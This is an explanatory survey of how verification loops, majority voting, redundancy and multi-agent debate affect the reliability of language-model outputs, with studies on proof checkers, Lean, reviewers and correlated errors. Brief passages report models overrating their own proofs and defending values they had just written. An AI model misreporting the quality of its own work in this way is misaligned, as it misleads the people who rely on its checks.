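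Some of this apparent skill may be recognition of style. In a second test, half of the solutions had the right numerical answer. With the strict prompt, the judge accepted only 16% of those, and 65% of the solutions it accepted were correct, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Under another prompt, training the judge by reinforcement learning raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 23% to 54% on proofs, but only from 60% to 63% on numerical answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had learned to spot missing justifications rather than false mathematics. On another set of proofs, they beat GPT-4.1's accuracy with a rule that mostly looked for the word "triangle" in the problem and a dashed line in the solution.

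Using the same model to generate and check adds another weakness. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source system for research-level proofs, reports that a verifier often missed subtle flaws in proofs written by the same model, even when generation and verification ran in separate calls. Its developers therefore moved to a more independent verification stage.

### Training the verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier instead of relying on a prompt. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, or 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier received a higher reward the closer its grade came to theirs.

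A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if the problems it reported did not exist. A generator that relied on such a report would revise the wrong things. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether each reported problem was real and justified the grade. When they added its scores to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so they are weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be.

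The generator also needed training to report flaws in its own proofs. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment, so it received a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In every later iteration, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average grades and selects eight of the reports from each proof's checks, preferably critical ones. It then writes one revision of the proof for each report. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 iterations. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate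 competition in which the best human scored 90.

These results also show that repeated checks of one proof do not err independently at a fixed rate. If the verifier rejected correct proofs 20% of the time, independently on each check, fewer than one correct proof in a million would pass 64 times. Yet every problem the system fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. The verifier must accept some correct proofs almost every time, and it could accept some wrong ones just as consistently.

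### A unanimous panel at the 2026 olympiad

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system uses three versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on examples of writing and checking proofs, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. It works only in ordinary mathematical language and uses no tools.

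The first round produces 384 proofs of each problem. Each of the two specially trained versions then judges every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgements. Otherwise, the system revises up to 16 of the best proofs using their critiques, for at most eight rounds. If it never accepts a proof, it submits the highest-ranked one.

The system officially entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. IMO graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, where no proof had won unanimous acceptance. The system's own verifier had estimated a total of about 32, as did a later jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share.

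To compare acceptance rules, the researchers took 300 proofs from a set of 30 practice problems and treated the jury's verdicts as correct. They chose many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates below are useful for comparing rules but not for estimating how often errors occur in ordinary use.

| Panel and votes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
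| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 (used at the IMO) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three versions, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The contest rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. This strictness suits the loop because accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Rejecting a correct one only delays it, since the proof usually keeps a high rank and remains available for revision or as the final submission.

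The rule accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Of the remaining two, one lost a point over a formality and one scored zero because a counterexample refuted its main claim. All three versions had given both of these proofs full marks eight times out of eight. Adding the third version to the panel removed two correct proofs but neither faulty one, which lowered the correct share from 92% to 91%. This result follows from the arithmetic when the remaining errors always pass.

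The true share may be even lower, because the jurors are also language models and had overrated the proofs of Problems 3 and 6.

Varied attempts helped more than additional attempts from one source. In the first round, doubling the reinforcement-learning version's attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the jury's total for the best proofs from 135 to 139 points. Using about the same number of tokens to add 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead raised it to 159.

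### Exact checkers

If the verifier never accepts wrong work, a is zero and all accepted work is correct, whatever the generator's success rate. Retrying then adds no errors to the accepted work, so even a generator that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useful if each attempt takes little enough time and compute. False rejections lead to more attempts but do not let errors through.

Proof assistants come closest to this ideal. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other programs can recheck an exported proof, so nobody has to rely on a single piece of software. One of de Moura's examples is a $1,000 prize problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which Alexeev and Mixon had ChatGPT write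 the Lean proof.

Lean has since checked a far larger result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which settles a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a group of agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean and verifying it. Because Lean checked the proof, readers who trust Lean don't have to rely on a model's judgment of the argument.

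The reader still needs to confirm that the formal theorem expresses the intended claim. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may omit a condition, strengthen an assumption or use the wrong definition. If the statement's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean will correctly accept the proof even though it establishes nothing useful.

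Errors of this kind are common when models translate mathematics into Lean. In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the task and gave it eight attempts at each statement. On average over six benchmarks, at least one attempt compiled for 88% of the statements, but at least one both compiled and preserved the meaning for only 72%. For combinatorics, the figures were 93% and 47%. Compiling shows only that a statement is valid Lean, so a loop that checked nothing else would keep many translations that differ in meaning from the originals.

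Pu and colleagues therefore put two verifiers in the loop that produced their training data. Lean compiled each statement, and a language model, QwQ-32B, compared its meaning with the original. Failed statements went back with the compiler's messages or the model's objections, for at most three rounds. The second and third rounds supplied 31% of the statements they kept. Lean's check of form is exact, but QwQ-32B can misjudge whether the meanings match.

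Software tests have a similar limit because their results are exact only for the inputs and expected outputs that a person or model chose.

### When a second review adds noise

The olympiad systems use repeated checks to decide whether to accept a proof. Many other loops use a reviewer's findings as a list of things to fix, so each false finding creates unnecessary work.

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece in a fresh session without access to the process that produced it. In the main comparison, the reviewer then asked questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer reviewed the work again with the questions and answers.

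Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of findings that are real) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds). F1 is high only if both are high. The other figures in the table are averages per piece.

| Procedure | Planted errors found (of 5) | False findings | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
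| Second review with the earlier questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second review raised recall from 53% to 61%, but false findings rose by 62% and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. It added about nine false findings for every new real one. According to Song, the first review had found the easy errors, so a reviewer asked to find more produced speculative complaints about style or unlikely cases. Some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work.

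Part of the drop in F1 comes from the scoring. Song counted a second description of the same error against precision, although a program could remove duplicates. Leaving duplicates out of the averages shrinks the drop from about 0.07 to about 0.04. Song's scoring would also count a genuine flaw as a false finding if Song had not planted it.

The study used one model and 30 pieces of work, and it ran the second review from scratch only once per piece, but the others three times. It does not show that extra checks are generally harmful. In both this study and the olympiad systems, further checks catch more real errors and raise more false alarms. A false alarm leads to another attempt in an olympiad system, but in Song's experiment it goes straight into the result. A loop could keep the gain in recall by adding a step that tests each complaint, as the meta-verifier does in DeepSeekMath-V2.

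Song's figures are also a reason not to use "no complaints" as a stopping rule. If a reviewer reports more than five false problems per piece, the loop would rarely end, and every needless revision risks damaging correct work.

### A verification loop in a production agent

Few studies separate the effect of a verification loop from that of the rest of the system. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) attempts this for Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Leni's developer conducted the evaluation.

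The most detailed results come from 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the spreadsheet without seeing what its formulas evaluate to. LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and a small model trained as a verifier compares the new values with the task. If the verifier finds a discrepancy, Claude corrects the spreadsheet and the verifier checks again, at most twice.

The full system completed 91.25% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 alone completed 80.25%, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard. Better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for 9.5 points of the 11-point difference, and the verification loop added the other 1.5 points, or six tasks.

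The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets it checked contained errors. The verifier flagged eight of those 40 and none of the 357 correct spreadsheets. Claude repaired six of the eight. The catch rate was 20% and the fix rate 75%, so the repair rate was 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. Dastidar estimates that catching more errors could add up to eight points, while fixing more of the flagged ones could add at most half a point.

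Like repeated revision, such a loop helps only if it repairs more outputs than it damages. About 90% of the spreadsheets were correct before the check, and the loop repaired 15% of the rest, so it would have lowered the score if it had damaged more than about one correct spreadsheet in 60. The verifier missed 80% of errors but was still useful because it left correct spreadsheets unchanged.

Dastidar then replaced the small verifier with the model that had produced the spreadsheet and left the rest of the loop unchanged. The loop rescued two tasks instead of six, because the model tended to defend the values it had just written. In a separate test with questions based on invented facts, a similar replacement lowered the system's rejection rate for false premises by four to five percentage points.

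The small replacement verifier was both independent of the generator and trained for verification. Separating the effects of these two changes would require a third test with a large general model that had not written the spreadsheet. Each comparison also rests on a single run, and with only six rescues, a difference of four tasks could be partly due to chance.

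## Voting and redundancy as error correction

Redundancy means doing the same job several times and comparing the results. It fails when the attempts share the same error, as when the olympiad panel unanimously approved two faulty proofs. But when errors are independent, a vote can be far more reliable than any single voter, a mathematical result that long predates language models.

### Condorcet's voters and von Neumann's machine

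In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If every member has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and members err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. When p is below one half, a larger group is less likely to be right. With p = 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

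If there are more than two possible answers and the most common one wins, the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer, even if it falls short of a majority.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Under premises they consider more defensible, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. Without such premises, adding votes can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single answer is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over many answers is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy is about 50%.

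Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, add that the two conditions are in tension. For example, giving every agent the same reference document may make each one more accurate, but a mistake in the document will then mislead them all.

Condorcet assumed that votes are counted correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956). He asked how to build a reliable computer when every component sometimes fails, including the ones that count votes.

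The basic component has three input wires and outputs whatever signal at least two of them carry, except that with probability ε it outputs the opposite. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is therefore wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

An engineer can build three copies of a circuit, feed their outputs into a vote counter that returns the majority result, and repeat this at each stage. If the vote counter never fails, an error rate of 5% falls to 0.7% after one stage and approaches zero after more. If it fails with a small probability ε, the error rate settles at roughly ε + 3ε². A vote counter that fails 8% of the time gives a final error rate of just over 10%. If it fails at least one time in six, the error rate approaches 50% as stages are added.

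The final component also limits this design, because the output cannot be more reliable than the component that produces it. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires. A signal counted as "yes" if at least 93% of the wires were active and "no" if at most 7% were. With components that failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes needed about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors.

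The scheme depends on errors being independent. If they may be dependent, the best upper bound that can be guaranteed in general on the error rate is ε + 3η, which grows at every stage. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires between stages, and warned that a machine with feedback might otherwise retain its errors and perpetuate them.

When agents vote, an ordinary program can usually count the votes, so ε is practically zero. The limit applies again if a language model has to count them, for instance because it must judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

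### A vote on every move

MAKER applies this old idea to a long chain of language-model calls. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that reasoning models asked for the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

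MAKER repeats the same procedure for each move:

1. The harness gives a fresh agent the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The agent has to return one move and the position that results from it.
2. The harness discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It keeps collecting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.
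4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Voting on single moves makes the method practical. If each move is right 99% of the time, two attempts at the same move usually agree. But a reply containing 1,000 moves is entirely correct only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the harness would have to generate a huge number of replies before the correct one gained a lead. For a given k, the expected computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

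### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer wins when it is k votes ahead. One way for this to happen is a sequence with j wrong votes and j + k right ones, which has probability pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio does not depend on j, so it holds for every such pair of sequences, and the chance that the vote picks the wrong answer is

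e = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ) ≈ ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ

The approximation is good when p is close to 1. Each additional vote of lead then divides the error rate by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99.

The product rule for chains gives the chance of completing all s steps as (1 − e)ˢ, or about exp(−s × e). The table shows this chance for the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Wrong moves expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a flawless run |
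|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

To reach a chosen chance of success t, s × e must be no more than −ln(t). Solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(s / −ln(t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, a lead of k = 5 votes would give a task of a billion steps a 90% chance of success. Since each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the length of the task.

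The result is much more sensitive to p. At p = 0.6, a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle would require a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per move. At p = 0.5, the right and wrong answers are equally likely to win, and below that, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often each of several models chose the right move from random positions in the puzzle. They picked gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without separate reasoning, because they expected its price and accuracy to make the total cost much lower than with the other proprietary models. It needed a lead of three votes for a predicted success rate of 95%. By the formula above, that lead is enough only if fewer than about 0.36% of moves are wrong, so the model was more accurate than the 99% in the table.

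The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most votes ended after the minimum of three replies, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after that. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have chosen the right move every time.

The errors were not fully independent, though. In an early test, two runs over the same 10,000 moves never failed on the same move. This is weak evidence, because with so few errors, independent runs would probably not have shared one either. In the full run, if errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

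Discarding long replies removed some of the shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. They usually came from an agent that had made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. The final configuration set the limit at 750 tokens.

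Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top. In the published examples of wrong replies, the agent mistook the first disk listed on one peg, disk 14, for the top disk, which was disk 2, and so made the illegal move of placing disk 13 there. The wrong replies also disagreed about where to write disk 13 in the new position. Exact matching counted them as different answers, which probably helped by splitting the votes for the same illegal move.

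A few moves with high error rates could ruin a run while barely changing the average. Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time on most moves but only 60% of the time on one move in 10,000. Its average error rate rises from 0.100% to 0.104%. If every move had that average error rate, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 99.9% chance of a flawless run. But each of the run's roughly 105 harder moves has a 23% chance of going wrong even with that lead, so the real chance is practically zero. If the agent gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one on even one move, requiring a larger lead makes failure more likely.

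### From puzzle moves to open-ended work

Three features of the task made this possible. First, the prompt contained a complete strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk to the next peg in a fixed rotation, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. Second, each agent needed only the position of the disks and the previous move, so none had to read a long history that might contain mistakes. Third, a program could check whether two answers were the same. The puzzle also has a known solution, which let the researchers measure p in advance.

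Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. Their result is evidence that error correction works over a million dependent calls, but it is not evidence that voting extends what a model can work out.

Some real work resembles the puzzle, such as copying fields from many forms or applying a fixed rule to every record in a database. Adding the median function to an existing program resembles it less. Someone has to decide what the steps are, and a vote on code has to compare outputs on test inputs, so it covers only those inputs. For a report or a design, a model would have to decide which answers match, and its own errors would limit the vote's reliability, the kind of limit von Neumann found.

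A mistake in the plan is worse than a mistake in one step, because every voter receives the same plan. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the agents could have agreed unanimously on wrong moves, and the vote would not have revealed the error.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards planning by vote by having agents multiply long numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy rose with the required number of votes, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. But multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways of splitting it up, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks that have neither. The researchers leave open whether some important problems cannot be broken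 into small enough steps.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote selects the output. Writing everything several times was expensive, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, so people have begun to experiment with the method again.

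The best-known test of the method is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They shared a specification but worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran a million more on it.

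Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Similar backgrounds do not seem to explain this, since the faults behind the joint failures turned up at both universities. The researchers did not blame the specification either. Some mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lie on a line, for example, a program can test whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

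Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual faults more easily than common ones. If so, this filtering makes the surviving programs better and their remaining errors more alike. The same could happen when a harness runs tests on several agents' code before it takes a vote.

The experiment shows that reliability calculations that assume programs fail independently can be far too optimistic, at least for this one small program, but it does not show that N-version programming is useless. The count includes every test on which several programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed, so it does not measure how often a vote would have chosen a wrong answer.

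### How often different models make the same mistake

One way to make errors less alike is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by comparing 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 others. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

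Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore add less variety than expected. Shared errors also distort automatic grading. When one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

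The comparison with random choice overstates how alike the models are. If one wrong option is especially tempting, even unrelated test-takers will often choose it. A wrong answer key also inflates the apparent similarity, because good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often wrong answers to each question coincide, then compares the pair with that estimate. The cause of the agreement doesn't matter for a vote, since a tempting wrong option wins whether or not the models are alike.

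*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of this gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. Identifying the best model also requires testing them first. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 independent random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time if each question had four options.

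Averaging predictions has the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging n forecasts with equally large errors and correlation ρ between them multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance by 15%, and averaging more cannot reduce it by more than 23%. Three independent forecasts would reduce it by 67%. Some of the correlation may come from the events rather than the models, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

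### Claims that more rounds cannot settle

In all these cases, every agent answers the same question. Agents can also check different, overlapping parts of a task, and then it matters which agent checks what. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) model such systems with the mathematics of low-density parity-check codes. These codes protect a digital message with many small checks, each covering a few bits, so that a receiver can recover lost bits from the ones that arrived.

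In the model, a task consists of many claims that are either true or false. For each claim, one agent reports the correct verdict or abstains. Other agents check small groups of claims and report whether every claim in the group is true, unless they time out. Messages between agents can also get lost. A failed check shows that at least one claim in the group is false, but it identifies which one only if all the others are already known to be true.

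The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 wrongly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1). The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm their steps, and the agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A check of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. A check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, step 3 must be wrong. Together, the agents find an error that the agent for step 3 did not report.

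If the agent for step 2 also abstains, the failed check shows that step 2 or step 3 is wrong, but not which. A third check covers steps 2, 3 and 4, so it can't distinguish between them either. Exchanging the same messages again adds no information, so both steps stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a cluster a certificate-stopping set, and prove that the process always ends with the largest one among the claims that were unresolved at the start. A further check would resolve both steps if it covered step 2 but not step 3. For example, a check of steps 1 and 2 would pass, leaving step 3 as the only possible error.

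For large random networks, the theory predicts what share of claims will stay open. In one standard parity-check design, each claim belongs to three checks and each check covers six claims. When no check fails and no message is lost, this network resolves almost all claims if fewer than about 43% are open at the start. Above that level, a substantial share stays open. Simulations matched the predictions closely except in networks with many short loops, where up to 4.7 times as many claims stayed open.

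The theory also shows that different failures need different repairs. In the same design, with 40% of the claims open at the start, losing 10% of messages left 33% unresolved, while timeouts in 10% of checks left only 15% unresolved. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for working systems, because few real verifiers work like a parity check, which reports whether the number of true claims in its group is odd or even.

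The most important restriction is that agents in the model can abstain but never report anything false. The theory leaves out confident wrong messages and correlated failures. In the proof, suppose the agent for step 2 abstains and the agent for step 3 wrongly reports that its step is valid. The failed check of steps 1, 2 and 3 then implicates step 2, and the system rejects it even though it is correct.

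The model therefore suits proof checkers and similar tools that either give a reliable verdict or none at all. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik tested it only in simulations. Before applying it to real agents, they recommend auditing a sample of definite verdicts to find what share is wrong. The model's predictions apply only if that share is negligible compared with the reliability the system needs.

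## Debate among agents that must agree on an answer

A majority vote is most reliable when agents err independently. Debate removes that independence, because each agent reads the others' answers before the group settles on one. But an agent that has made a mistake may recognise a better argument and change its answer. Debate is better than a vote only if these corrections outweigh the cases in which a wrong answer persuades an agent that was right.

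### The first experiments

In one debate run by Du and colleagues, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 and the other gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the other's work, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560, while the second keeps 595. After another exchange, both answer 595.

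The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds.

| Task | One answer | After self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | not tested | 45.2% |

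Only the arithmetic result shows a clear advantage over voting. On GSM8K, debate led by just four questions out of 100. Du and colleagues left out the vote on the last three tasks because they considered the answers hard to compare, but MMLU questions have four fixed options, so a vote would have been easy. Debate also used more responses than the vote did, which Huang and colleagues later criticised as unfair.

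Debate, unlike voting, can reach an answer that no agent gave at first. In one debate, ChatGPT and Google's Bard were asked how long a download takes if it has to restart from the beginning after 40% of the file. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's faulty solution, ChatGPT found the right answer, 160 minutes. Of 20 such problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17.

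Accuracy in arithmetic rose with each round of debate up to the fourth and then levelled off. The agents nearly always agreed in the end, sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently affirmed. Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompting them to keep their own answers for longer slowed agreement and improved the result.

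### Five agents on seven benchmarks

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of the gain comes from having several agents and how much from their discussion. Five copies of a model answered each question, then debated for up to five rounds. The researchers recorded the majority answer before and after the debate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | One agent | Vote, no debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
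|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 47.6% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Picking the more helpful or harmless text | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
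| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

Five agents that debated for five rounds did worse on average than one agent answering once. After two rounds, debate trailed the vote on average only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five benchmarks, it beat the vote by an average of 1.3 points. The evidence for voting was stronger with Llama-3.1-8B, where voting won on five of the seven benchmarks and averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.3% after two rounds of debate and 67.6% after five.

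Part of the disagreement with Du and colleagues comes from how a program extracts the agents' answers. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. With this format, Qwen's vote on GSM8K was right 94.0% of the time and its two-round debate 88.7%. With the older extraction method, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. Some of debate's reported advantage may therefore have come from revised answers that were easier for the program to read.

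The gap between debate and voting was smaller with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting and two rounds of debate scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents, debate beat voting by less than a point on one of four benchmarks and tied or trailed it on the others. These models already answered most of the arithmetic and everyday questions correctly, so neither method could raise their scores much.

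### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet-multinomial model. Whenever an agent reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

The theorem then takes three steps:

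1. Let a be the weight on the right answer and s the total weight, so the agent is right with probability p = a/s.
2. The agent reads n answers, including its own. If each is right with probability p, it expects to read np right answers.
3. Its expected chance of being right after the update is (a + np)/(s + n). Since a = ps, this equals p(s + n)/(s + n), which is p.

A round of debate can by luck raise or lower an agent's chance of being right, but the average change is zero, so the process is a martingale.

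Step 2 depends on symmetry, meaning that each agent must read answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds if all agents are identical and read one another's answers, but it can fail if they differ or if each reads only some of the others.

The rule for updating the weights is a stronger assumption. An agent that only counts answers is swayed no more by a good argument than by a bad one. If it could tell them apart, it would give right answers extra weight and p would rise. The theorem shows that debate without such judgement cannot improve average accuracy, but leaves open whether language models have it.

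Debate can also make the group's answer less accurate while the agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If debate makes them all agree while the average stays at 60%, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because it can no longer outvote individual errors. This loss can begin with the first exchange. In the model, if each agent starts with a weight of three on the right answer and two on a single wrong one, one exchange lowers the vote's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average.

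The effect reverses on questions that agents usually get wrong. If each of five independent agents is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time. If debate made all five agree without changing their average accuracy, the vote would be right 40% of the time. Debate may therefore appear to help on hard questions even if the agents learn nothing from it.

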